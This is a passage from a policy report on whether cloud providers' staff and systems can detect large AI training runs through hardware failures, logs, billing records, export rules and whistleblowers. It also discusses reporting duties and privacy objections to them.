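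The visible drop in power becomes smaller and much shorter. Suppose again that each GPU's power falls by 500 watts when it stops, with no smoothing. Under the old method, the site's draw falls by 49 megawatts for ten minutes. With the new method and Meta's fixes, it falls by that much for about a minute and a half, then stays about 4 megawatts below normal for most of the next eight minutes because one group is out of action. It dips briefly again when that group returns. In five-minute averages, the first dip would appear as a drop of about 15 megawatts.

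The sign would be stronger on the meter of the building where the fault occurred. Meta keeps each group within one building and has 12 groups in four buildings, an average of three each. In a building with three groups, losing one would cut the training load by about a third until that group restarted.

Other companies have also shortened their stops. Salpekar and colleagues note that Google reported a system for its Gemini models that continues training on fewer chips after a local failure. TrainMover, built by Lao and colleagues, keeps a spare machine warmed up and reduced the interruption to about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs. ByteDance has a faster way to restart a job after a code change, which took 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, compared with nearly 13 minutes for the ordinary method. The company also holds non-urgent code changes for up to a day and makes them the next time the job fails,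 so the job stops once instead of twice.

Many breakdowns do not leave the provider with a broken part either. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, retrying resolved 23% of failures, and going back to an earlier version of the code resolved another 9%. *Leto* cites a smaller study, on 256 GPUs, in which restarting the training software resolved 73% of failures. It predicts that such failures will become more common, because newer hardware is better at confining an error to one program while the chip keeps working.

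## Which staff a breakdown brings in

If a restart fixes a breakdown, the provider's staff may never hear about it. They will eventually hear about a dead GPU, because the provider owns it and has to repair or replace it. By then the training run has usually moved to another server, so the person handling the broken GPU may have no reason to ask what it was used for.

### One faulty GPU

When a GPU in a rented cluster loses contact with the rest of its server, Nvidia's driver, the program through which the server controls the GPU, writes the error number 79 to the server's log. These error numbers are called XIDs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs, matches each number to a remedy. The remedy is to reboot the server for 79, to reset the GPU for 119, 145 or 149, and only to restart the customer's program for 31 or 43.

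Monitoring software detects the number and raises an alarm. The scheduler then cordons the server, meaning it places no more work there, and the job restarts on a spare. Lablup's software does this automatically for faults that need work on the hardware, and for milder faults it retries the job without cordoning the server. On bare metal, the alarm, the cordon and the restart can all happen in the customer's software, and the provider may not yet know anything is wrong.

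The provider's staff get involved if the reboot fails. The customer or the provider's own health check opens a support ticket, and an on-call engineer confirms the fault and decides whether the customer needs another server. A technician replaces the faulty part at the rack, and parts under warranty go back to the manufacturer.

| Step | Who or what handles it | Information available | Information usually missing |
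|---|---|---|---|
| Error code | GPU driver | Fault number, GPU, time | Customer's name, size of the job |
| Alarm | Monitoring software | The server's identity and recent readings | Purpose of the job |
| Cordon | Scheduler | Which server to avoid, and often which job it was running | Purpose, unless the job's name gives it away |
| Replacement server | Provider's placement system or customer's scheduler | Type and location of server; the provider's system also has the account | What the servers are computing |
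| Support ticket | Support staff | Account, fault, urgency, anything the customer adds | Purpose, unless the customer mentions it |
| Diagnosis | On-call engineer | Fault history, and sometimes the customer's logs | Purpose, if there are no logs |
| Repair | Data-centre technician | Rack position, serial number, part to change | Often even the account |
| Return | Manufacturer | Serial number, fault, test results | Account and job |

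The last four rows describe ordinary repair practice, not any one provider's procedure. CoreWeave, for example, advertises its fleet team and a 24-hour support desk, but its description of them does not cover technicians or returns.

Urgency is probably the most revealing item in the table. A company serving a finished model can lose one server out of thousands and wait days for a repair. If a customer with 4,000 servers reports one dead GPU and wants a replacement within the hour, a support engineer who knows how training works can guess that the customer is training a model. The guess would often be right, although large scientific simulations also stop when one server fails.

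A long series of tickets may draw attention to the machines more than to the job. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of training. A hardware team that saw this pattern would want to know what was wrong with those three, and could find out without learning how many other servers the job was using.

### Companies that repair their own machines

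Meta and ByteDance own the machines covered by their failure records, so the technician who replaces a GPU works for the same company as the researcher whose run the failure stopped, and neither has to infer much from a ticket.

Only three of the 419 unexpected interruptions to Llama 3's training needed significant manual intervention, but that figure covers only the work of keeping the run going. Faulty GPUs caused about a third of the interruptions, and restarting the job on other machines does not repair them. Technicians may have been doing repairs every day that this figure leaves out.

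Lablup reproduces ByteDance's classification of failures in clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs. Hardware inside a server caused 56% of them, software inside a server 28%, and unreachable machines 6%. GPU memory errors alone made up 39%. A provider with the same mix would mostly need hardware staff, who are the least likely to see any of the customer's work. However, many memory errors do not require a new part, so there would be fewer repairs than these shares suggest.

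*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* is Meta's study of two clusters with 24,000 GPUs between them. A reviewer of the paper pointed out that Meta can connect its health checks to its job scheduler more easily than a lab that relies on an outside company, because Meta's researchers and facilities belong to the same company. A lab that rents machines has to divide that work with its provider, and who at the provider learns about the job depends on how they divide it.

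### OPT-175B on rented machines

One of the most detailed accounts of training on rented machines also comes from Meta, which rented a cluster in late 2021 to train OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters. The provider was apparently Microsoft. Meta's logbook mentions only a "cloud", but the same tools appear in a companion logbook for smaller models under names that contain "azure". Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says the company released the full logbook partly to show how much human work a training run needs when the machines become unstable.

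*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a training run on 992 A100 GPUs in 124 servers. It reports that over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the team cycled out more than 100 servers. The team estimates that at least 70 more restarts happened automatically. They got this number by subtracting the manual restarts from the servers cycled out, which assumes roughly one server cycled out per restart. In a manual restart, the team paused the run, ran diagnostic tests to find the suspect servers, cordoned them, and resumed from the last checkpoint.

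Meta's own engineers replaced the servers. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes, quotes a logbook entry in which the team replaced servers 1 and 39 "in cloud UI", meaning through the provider's web interface. The customer clicks a button and the provider's software finds another server, so nobody at Microsoft needed to talk to anyone at Meta. According to the logbook, the team hurried because idle servers cost $2,500 an hour.

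The provider's systems would still have recorded that one account replaced more than 100 servers of the same type in two months, in a cluster of just over 120. Someone reviewing hardware quality could easily have noticed this, and would probably have asked why so many A100 servers were failing. A reviewer who wondered why each failure mattered so much to one customer might have guessed that the customer was training a model, but the quoted entries do not show whether anyone did.

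Training OPT took far more manual work than training Llama 3, which ran on a much larger cluster. Per 1,000 servers per day, Zhang and colleagues restarted OPT manually about 4.7 times, while Meta's Llama 3 team made about 0.03 significant interventions. A manual restart may be less serious than a "significant" intervention, but the gap is more than a hundredfold, which suggests that engineers learned to automate most of this work within about three years.

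### Customers who keep their own spares

If a customer keeps a few servers in reserve, the provider's support desk may not hear about most failures. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on a cluster that Nvidia hosted and maintained. The team used 60 servers, or 480 GPUs, and kept four more as spares. They had hardware problems almost every week, and when a server failed, they swapped in a spare and relaunched the run from the latest checkpoint.

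| Model | Servers in the job | Servers in reserve | Who replaced a faulty server |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 124 | Up to 4 | Meta's team, partly through the provider's web interface |
| K2 | 60 | 4 | The developers |
| Solar Open, on Lablup's cluster | 60 | 3 | Cluster software or the operators |

The figure for OPT is an inference. According to the course notes, the team had 1,024 GPUs, four servers more than the job used.

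If K2's developers lost one server a week, their four spares would have lasted about a month even if Nvidia had repaired nothing. The spares made each repair less urgent, and urgency is the best clue in a support ticket.

A much larger cluster would use up its spares faster. A job on 100,000 GPUs that kept 4% of its 12,500 servers in reserve would have 500 spares. If it had 30 to 80 breakdowns a day and hardware caused about 78% of them, it could lose 23 to 62 servers a day, and the reserve would last 8 to 22 days. This estimate is pessimistic because a restart clears many hardware faults and the server can stay. But the customer would still have to keep exchanging broken servers for repaired ones, so the provider's technicians would be working on its cluster nearly every day of the run.

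Spare servers do not help with every fault. Liu and colleagues' paper lists, among other failures, a cloud service interruption caused by a network problem, a temporary failure of an Nvidia service, and a shortage of disk space. Provider staff have to fix a network or service failure, but they can usually do so without looking at any one customer, because it may affect many.

Faults that produce no error code are harder to deal with. Liu and colleagues sometimes found that training slowed down because the GPUs were using too few of their computing units. Lablup's operators repeatedly excluded two servers for running slowly, and could identify such servers only by noticing that some training sessions ran faster than others. To get such a fault fixed, a customer has to tell the provider what speed it expected, which usually means describing the job.

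#### What customers cannot see

Customers on rented machines also lack information that the provider has. Hoffman and Smith (2026), in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers*, drew on two years of running Nvidia's GPU fleets on the largest clouds. They warned that even a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day once a customer has more than 10,000 GPUs, and that some states of the hardware beneath the customer's machines are "invisible" to the customer. If Nvidia's engineers, who know its chips better than anyone, could not see the cause of a fault, most customers would have to open a ticket with the provider, even if they had excellent engineers.

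Some customers work closely with provider staff from the start. Imbue, an AI company that trained a 70-billion-parameter model, installed the operating system on each of its servers itself. When its installation software could not communicate reliably with the servers' management chips, Imbue read each machine's network address directly through the chips' interface. Few customers have more control over their machines, yet Imbue thanked five named people at Voltage Park, a company that rents out GPUs, for their support throughout the project. Those five must have known that they were helping to train a model. They could have learned this while setting up the cluster, so the acknowledgement doesn't show whether hardware failures had anything to do with it.

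### What managed platforms see

On a managed training service, an engineer at the provider may read the customer's logs. The best evidence is *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of 428 reports of failed training jobs on a cloud company's platform between May 2023 and April 2024. The paper doesn't name the company, but three of the researchers work at Huawei Cloud. The platform, probably the one LLMPrism runs on, serves internal teams and partner companies, which have a closer relationship with their provider than most outside customers would.

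When a job fails, the user can submit a report, which the platform automatically assigns to a site reliability engineer. The report describes the job, its hardware and software, and what went wrong. The user also uploads monitoring data, most often the training logs. The engineer reads these, talks to the user and to other teams, and recommends a fix, which the user applies before restarting the job. Afterwards the engineer adds the cause to the report and files it for future reference.

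In 89.9% of the cases, engineers had to analyse the logs in detail by hand. Crashes during training accounted for 57.5% of the reports and failures to start for 21.3%. Another 16.6% involved jobs that had slowed down or hung, such as a run that stalled at one step and sent no data across the network. Hardware faults were the most common cause. Users' mistakes came second, even though users usually check for these before asking for help. An engineer looking for an error in a customer's settings learns far more about the job than one replacing a network card.

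These engineers saw a lot about the jobs, which used 941 accelerators on average and had models averaging 72.8 billion parameters. Jiang, Li and colleagues could calculate the average model size only because the platform had its users' model sizes.

However, the 428 reports left after the researchers removed duplicates amount to little more than one a day, on a platform that runs hundreds of training jobs daily. The study covered only large jobs, so the total number of reports was probably higher, but many failures must still have ended with a restart and no conversation.

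#### Alibaba's black boxes

*Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that 43.4% of the training tasks in the top 5% by resource use on Alibaba Cloud ended abnormally. It described one recovery on 256 GPUs that took 68 minutes. The job hung for 30 minutes before a timer ran out, waited 9 minutes to go back into the queue, took 14 minutes to set up its software, and spent 15 minutes repeating lost work.

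He and colleagues report that restarting fixes 73% of errors and that 37% require removing a server from the cluster. These figures add up to 110%, so the split is rough at best. When a server has to be removed, someone must find the faulty machine, take it out, reconfigure the job for fewer GPUs, and adapt the checkpoint to match. This can take from several hours to several days.

A provider may learn little from a failed job, because common schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes treat a job as a black box. They can retry it or move it to a spare server, but diagnosing the failure is left to the training job and the people who run it. If those people work for the customer, a provider could have records of thousands of abnormal endings that none of its staff had investigated.

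#### When several companies share the monitoring

In an unusual case, a failure on Lablup's cluster brought in other companies too. The telecoms company SKT, the AI developer Upstage, the storage company VAST Data, Nvidia's Korean branch and Lablup itself shared one monitoring system while training Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters. Storage became a bottleneck when about 60 servers ran together, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. Lablup writes that no team could have isolated the cause alone.

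This kind of breakdown can therefore reveal a training job to people who work for neither the provider nor the customer. To fix the fault, a storage supplier's engineers would have to learn roughly how many servers were saving checkpoints, and how often. Most suppliers get less access than these five companies gave one another, but a provider that buys its storage from another firm may need similar help when a large customer's checkpoints overload that storage.

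### How much automation keeps people out

Automatic recovery reduces the need for people, though less at some sites than Meta's three interventions suggest. Lablup studied 12 cases in which its software had retried a failed job repeatedly, 73 attempts in all. The job recovered in four cases (33.3%), compared with a 12.5% success rate for manual recovery. In the other eight, someone had to find out why the job still wasn't working. The median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic retries and 3.3 hours without. Twelve cases are too few to support a general rate.

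Until failures can be predicted better, staff are also unlikely to look at a job before it stops, because the warning signs vary so much. Lablup compared 751 metrics around 10 GPU failures and found none that stood out across all the types of fault.

When automation does work, it tends to need more information about the job. Unicron, a system that He and colleagues propose, monitors each GPU with a program on every server and uses a coordinator to decide how to rearrange the job after a fault. To do this well, the coordinator needs data on how the customer has divided the model among the GPUs, which Slurm and Kubernetes do not have. They tested Unicron on only 128 GPUs, so it is better evidence of where the engineering is heading than of what providers run now.

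L4 has searched the logs on Jiang, Li and colleagues' platform since June 2024. One job can produce several terabytes of logs a day. L4 discards messages that also appear in other jobs' logs, then looks for servers and training steps that behave differently from the rest. In tests, it ranked the faulty server among the five most likely 80% of the time. Engineers can add the patterns it finds to a library, so the platform can match later failures against them. As the library grows, engineers will probably examine less of the customers' logs and leave more to the software.

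In its sales material, CoreWeave also offers to keep customers' GPUs healthy for them, and says they get up to 96% "goodput", against an industry average of 90%. Goodput is the share of time or capacity that produces useful work. To measure it for a training run, someone has to know when the run was making progress. These are marketing figures, but a company that sells uninterrupted training has a commercial reason to record when training stops. CoreWeave promises that dedicated teams monitor the customer's whole cluster environment, so some of its staff should know the largest customers' clusters well.

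### What an engineer could work out from a log

A log can also answer a question that a bill cannot, which is how much computation a training run has used. For each token, a forward pass needs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about three times as much, which gives a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

For Llama 3, the formula gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches Meta's published total. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should count only the parameters that process each token. An engineer can usually find the model's size in the job's settings and estimate the tokens by multiplying the number of steps by the tokens per step. A model that used a trillion parameters per token would pass 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

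The engineers in Jiang, Li and colleagues' study had little reason to calculate a job's total operations. If the average job's 941 accelerators each ran as fast as Llama 3's GPUs, they would take more than eight years to reach 10^26 operations. A developer with a run of that many operations is more likely to rent bare-metal servers and employ its own reliability engineers, who would keep the logs.

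Hardware failures reveal a job to the provider's automated systems more reliably than to its staff. On bare metal, those systems can record each repair and replacement server, but staff may see only a series of faulty parts unless the customer needs help with a subtle problem. On a managed service, both the software and the engineers can identify the job as training, and an engineer with the logs could estimate its size. Published accounts of rented and shared clusters mostly involve about 1,000 GPUs or fewer, so they are weak evidence about the staff who look after a cluster a hundred times larger.

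No provider has published what its staff inferred about a customer's job while repairing its machines. Jiang, Li and colleagues withheld even the share of failures due to each type of cause, citing privacy. A company that withholds those figures is unlikely to publish its engineers' guesses about what customers are training.

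## Whether anyone connects the signs and reports them

An engineer who suspects that a customer is training a very large model would need colleagues' help to estimate the size of the run. Network engineers can find out how many GPUs are working on one job, billing staff know how long the customer has rented them, and the account manager knows who the customer is. Together they could predict roughly when the run would pass 10^26 operations. But each collects their information for a different purpose and can do their job without seeing the rest.

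### Separate teams

Providers have good reasons to limit what each employee can look up. If a technician's account shows only rack positions and fault codes, someone who steals the password learns nothing about the customers. The same limit also keeps the technician from finding out whose server they are repairing.

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, describes how the three largest providers protect customers' data. Microsoft and Amazon let customers keep their own encryption keys, and Google encrypts stored data by default. All three sell confidential computing and restrict when their staff may access customers' stored data. A manager could still combine the provider's own records, such as invoices and server counts, but would need a reason to do so.

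The largest customers probably get this attention anyway. SpaceX earns $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic, so its executives surely follow that account, and they can ask any team for its figures. They also have the most to lose by passing the information on. Contracts of this size usually require both sides to keep each other's business confidential, and Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice. Most executives would also see nothing to report, because training a large model is legal.

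### What Microsoft found when it looked

Microsoft's experience in 2025 suggests that a provider can learn a lot from its own files once it knows what to look for. In May the company announced that it had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products with help from an outside firm. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August *The Guardian*, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, and that Microsoft had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

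Smith wrote that Microsoft does not look at customers' content in such an investigation. The reviewers used the company's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. The evidence Smith mentioned was the ministry's consumption of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Billing and capacity staff routinely handle this kind of information.

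At least some of those records must have existed before August. The first review may have missed them because it investigated harm to people in Gaza rather than surveillance. *The Guardian* had relied on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees understood enough to speak to journalists. The newspaper also reported that senior executives doubted whether some staff in Israel had been open with the reviewers about what they knew.

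This case involved a military customer's data storage, and it reached the press because people thought it was wrong. An ordinary order for GPUs is unlikely to prompt a leak, so a provider may never get a tip that leads someone to check the files. The second review was also slow compared with a training run. Microsoft made its announcement seven weeks after the newspaper's report, while a run on 100,000 H100s could pass 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

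### Runs split between accounts or providers

Microsoft's reviewers could find what they were looking for because one company held the records. If a customer spreads its work over several accounts or providers, each set of records may look unremarkable. Seferis and Fist think providers could probably catch this, assuming that fewer than ten companies can host a frontier training run. Their method relies on identity checks and on shared reports of large jobs, which would replace the customer's legal name with an identifier.

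This scheme depends mainly on the identity checks. Two reports match only if both providers have given the same identifier to the same company, including any subsidiary or partner that rents on its behalf. A provider can't tell who controls a company from a name, a billing address and a credit card. Banks have to ask who owns their corporate customers for the same reason, and they have decades of rules and registers to draw on.

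The assumption about the number of providers may already be out of date. Anthropic alone rents from four providers, and CoreWeave and Oracle also rent out large clusters. Seferis and Fist consider the exact number unimportant. That is fair as long as every provider takes part, because customers can rent unreported from any that doesn't.

Renting from several providers is also normal business, so it tells an investigator little about an established developer. Pooled reports would be most useful for finding a company that nobody had thought of as a frontier developer. The pool could ignore small customers, because Seferis and Fist aim only to stretch a hidden run to three years or more. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10^26 operations would take three years on about 2,600 H100s:

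10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per second × 9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 2,600

So the pool would only need to find groups of related accounts that together held more than a few thousand H100s or the equivalent in newer chips.

American providers may hesitate to exchange customer records because they compete with one another. In 2023 Egan and Heim recommended that the US government publish guidance on how providers could share such information without breaking antitrust law. Reporting to a government office would avoid much of this difficulty. The argument that either route would work is still untested, because Seferis and Fist reasoned through possible scenarios without trying the method on real accounts.

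### A licence that depends on the customer

For years American export law gave providers little reason to ask who was behind an account. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that cloud computing did not fall under the export rules, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A provider with a data centre outside China could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that an exporter would have needed a licence to ship to that company.

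The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or in a country on a US list called D:5. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the countries on this list are under a US arms embargo and include China. The bureau will decide each application on its merits.

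"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of how fast a set of chips can work. For one chip the formula is:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 16,000. It performs about twice as many 8-bit operations, each half as long, so its TPP is the same in either format. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity over number formats that complicates a count of operations. The threshold is about 750 H100s.

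| Chip | Approximate TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 16,000 | 750 |
| AMD MI325X | just under 21,000 | 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 330 |

A cluster of 750 H100s fills 94 servers and draws about a megawatt. Renting it would cost about $1.5 million a month at October's price for completed rentals. Colossus 1 has nearly 300 times as many GPUs. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, so a Chinese company would cross the threshold long before it could attempt a frontier run in one place.

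TPP also measures speed, not total work, so a provider knows from the order whether a customer will exceed the threshold, without tracking chip-hours or estimating how busy the chips are. The kind of job hardly matters. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s to simulate the weather would also count, although the bureau's stated concern is the training and running of advanced models.

The rule has one exception, for commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems also run on GPUs and need to be trained. A provider that relies on the exemption has to know what the customer is doing, but customers on bare metal can withhold the readings that might confirm it. Many providers will probably ask for a written statement and have trouble checking it.

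#### What the provider has to find out

The bureau requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers, including direct or indirect ownership by people in the listed countries. Under American export regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them. A salesperson with doubts about a customer's ownership therefore can't protect the company by not asking. This gives providers a much stronger reason to connect their sales files with their capacity records than they had under the earlier law.

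The rule also applies if a data centre buys chips to serve European customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company. The owner or operator then needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such Chinese customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Those that continue without a licence face export restrictions themselves.

Splitting the work among one operator's sites may not keep a customer under the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning sites on a network that share resources and balance their workloads as a unit. The firm suggests that operators consider whether their sites count together, and that companies comment publicly on the threshold and how sites are added up. Two unconnected providers, each renting 500 H100s to the same Chinese company,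 would not obviously exceed the threshold, and neither could see the other's half.

The rule refers to overseas data centres, and the licence applies to chips that someone exports or puts to a new use abroad. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Virginia therefore seems to fall outside the rule. American developers also fall outside it, wherever they rent, unless a Chinese parent controls them.

The rule does create some regular reporting. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), shipments of advanced chips to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries now need a licence too, because the bureau thinks chips are likely to be diverted there. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports. These reports will help the bureau track chip shipments, but they will not cover training runs.

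An earlier rule placed similar duties on buyers inside China. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its export review policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as the H200. *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) explains that the Chinese importer must check its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, for instance through a cloud service. The bureau would have great difficulty checking whether the importer had done so, particularly if the prohibited user was the Chinese military.

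### Does anyone have to report a training run?

The US came closest to making cloud providers report training runs in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks. According to Lu, a provider would have had to tell the department that the run existed and give the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and IP address. Providers already have this information about their customers. The draft did not explain how to determine whether a model had the dangerous capabilities, and left that to the Secretary of Commerce.

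The proposal drew on two presidential orders, one from Trump's first term on identifying foreign cloud customers and Biden's 2023 order on training runs. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports. The identity checks rested mainly on the older order, but they had not become law either by the spring of 2026, when the commentary in *Issues in Science and Technology* found that providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. Egan and Heim had described the same gap in 2023.

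SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to ask customers about their business purpose and assess whether they intended to train a model above the bill's threshold. Account managers would have had to raise the question. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53, which the state adopted a year later, puts its main duties on developers.

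The European Union also relies on the developer. Its AI Act, adopted in June 2024, treats a model as a possible systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. Llama 3, at 3.8 × 10^25, would have required a notice. It is sensible to put this duty on the developer, which knows its own total better than any provider could estimate it. But the Act does not require matching reports from cloud providers, so the Commission has none to check when a developer fails to notify it.

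In late 2026, a provider hosting a run of 10^26 operations for an American developer would have no general duty to tell the US government about it. An employee who reported the run anyway would be disclosing lawful activity and might breach a confidentiality agreement.

### The privacy objection

A reporting duty would also face a challenge under the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and courts sometimes treat a private company as the government's agent. Lu argues that this could happen to a cloud provider that monitored customers' data without a purpose of its own. She also thinks that customers who encrypt their data can reasonably expect privacy even on someone else's machines. She thinks a law that forced providers to build tools for decrypting that data would probably violate the First Amendment as well, because it would compel them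 to write code, which she treats as a form of speech.

Egan and Heim reply that none of this is necessary. A provider already has each customer's usage figures, so a scheme based on the amount of computing would not require any loss of privacy. Lu accepts much of this. Under the American third-party doctrine, people have a weaker claim to privacy in information they have given to a business, and she thinks the doctrine may leave usage records with little protection. In her view, a government could permissibly require reports of the processing power used or the length of a training run.

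Lu objects to duties that require a provider to use its judgement or to access what the customer has stored. The 2024 proposal fails on that ground, because nobody can tell from a bill whether a model would be useful in a cyberattack. A provider would have had to inspect the training data or the model, or guess.

Workload classification is harder to categorise because it needs only the power, traffic and utilisation readings that providers collect to keep the service running, but produces an estimate that a job is probably training. In the example of 1,000 innocent jobs and 10 training runs, three-quarters of the alarms were false. A law requiring providers to report every alarm would mostly give the government the names of customers who had trained nothing. Providers could instead report the readings without an opinion, but then someone in government would need the skill to interpret them.

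Metadata can also be commercially sensitive. Huawei Cloud's researchers built a program that can recover the length of each training step from switch records alone, and a developer's rivals would want that information. Google and Amazon rent machines to Anthropic while building models that compete with it. A customer in that position might accept a report to the government more readily than wider sharing of the same data inside the provider, which gives the provider another reason to keep its teams separate.

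So the reply works well for establishing the size of a customer's rental, which is all the November rule depends on. It works less well for establishing that the customer is training a model, and not at all for establishing what the model can do.

### When the provider will not report

These duties only work if the provider obeys the law, or at least fears the penalties. If a government has told the provider to hide a run, an inspector could use a power meter that the provider doesn't control, though researchers have tested this only in simulation. The alternative is to rely on the provider's employees to report the run.

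Baker and colleagues describe narrow whistleblower programmes, in which staff report to inspectors and not to the public. How well a programme works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, while the usefulness of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

Large AI projects do involve many people. The paper on Llama 3 lists more than 500 authors. If each person who understood a secret project had the same chance *p* of reporting it, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people would report is:

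1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People who understand the project | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | nearly 100% |

The formula is optimistic because colleagues do not decide independently. They share loyalties and watch what happens to anyone who speaks up, and a state would choose them for their discretion. The value of *p* is also unknown, but the table still shows how much depends on the number of people who understand the job. On a rented cluster, most of those people work for the customer. The provider may have hundreds of staff who work on the machines, but perhaps only ten or twenty who know what the machines are for.

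#### Evidence from thirty whistleblowers

The best evidence on who reports comes from *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), which drew its cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. The researchers spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, looking for 58 facts in interviews, news reports and academic work. Where they could not establish a fact in some of the cases, they gave a range.

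At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. About 80% of these insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% of all the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, for example that a company was committing fraud on a large scale, even if they did not know the exact sums.

A technician who replaces one faulty GPU knows far less than that. The people at a provider who know a comparable amount are the account manager, the engineer who designed the cluster, the executives who approved the contract and, on a managed service, the reliability engineers who read the logs. There are fewer of them than technicians, and they are better paid and work more closely with the customer.

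The sample may exaggerate how much a whistleblower needs to know, because Beri and Baker included only famous cases in which the tip succeeded. An employee who reports a vague suspicion is less likely to persuade anyone, and so less likely to appear in the sample. A technician's report that one building is using far more spare parts than its declared work should require might never make the news, but it could still help an inspector who had other evidence. The sample also can't be used to estimate *p*, because it leaves out most of the people who knew about wrongdoing and said nothing.

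Between 57% and 67% of the 30 whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation (17 for certain and perhaps three more). Between 43% and 57% suffered career damage, and four received death threats. Fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40% of them before they spoke. Most of these cases took place in the United States, and employees of a provider hiding a run for an authoritarian state could expect worse.

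Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation, but more than 80% eventually reported it to an outsider. An internal report at an honest provider might reach the legal department and lead to a review like Microsoft's, but at a dishonest provider it would identify the employee to the people hiding the run.

A tip might well also come too late to stop a training run. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is quick for wrongdoing that typically lasted about three years, in the cases with a known end date, but a training run may last only three months. If the tip came after the model was finished, an inspector could still establish that a state had broken an agreement. Staff would have more time to speak up if the state kept training new models.

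#### Making it easier to speak

Beri and Baker recommend protecting whistleblowers from retaliation, giving them anonymous channels and paying them. Money motivated 27% of the whistleblowers in their sample, though few could have expected to receive any, and at least 87% appeared to have moral reasons. The model for payment is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from a tip. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the total paid at more than $2 billion since 2010.

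Payments of this kind are a share of legal penalties, so reporting a large but lawful training run would earn nothing. Export controls do carry penalties, and Beri and Baker name chip smuggling as one violation a whistleblower office could uncover. An employee who discovered that a customer was secretly Chinese-owned and renting 5,000 H100s overseas would now have a violation to report, if the data centre had no licence and the exemption did not apply.

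Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, was looking for ways to enforce an international ban on some kinds of AI research. He suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most to staff in a country that punished whistleblowers. He also suggests that intelligence agencies look for chip rentals in financial records. Renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million at current prices, and a payment of that size leaves records at banks that the provider doesn't control. Police could also pose as customers to catch chip owners who were willing to rent to a secret project.

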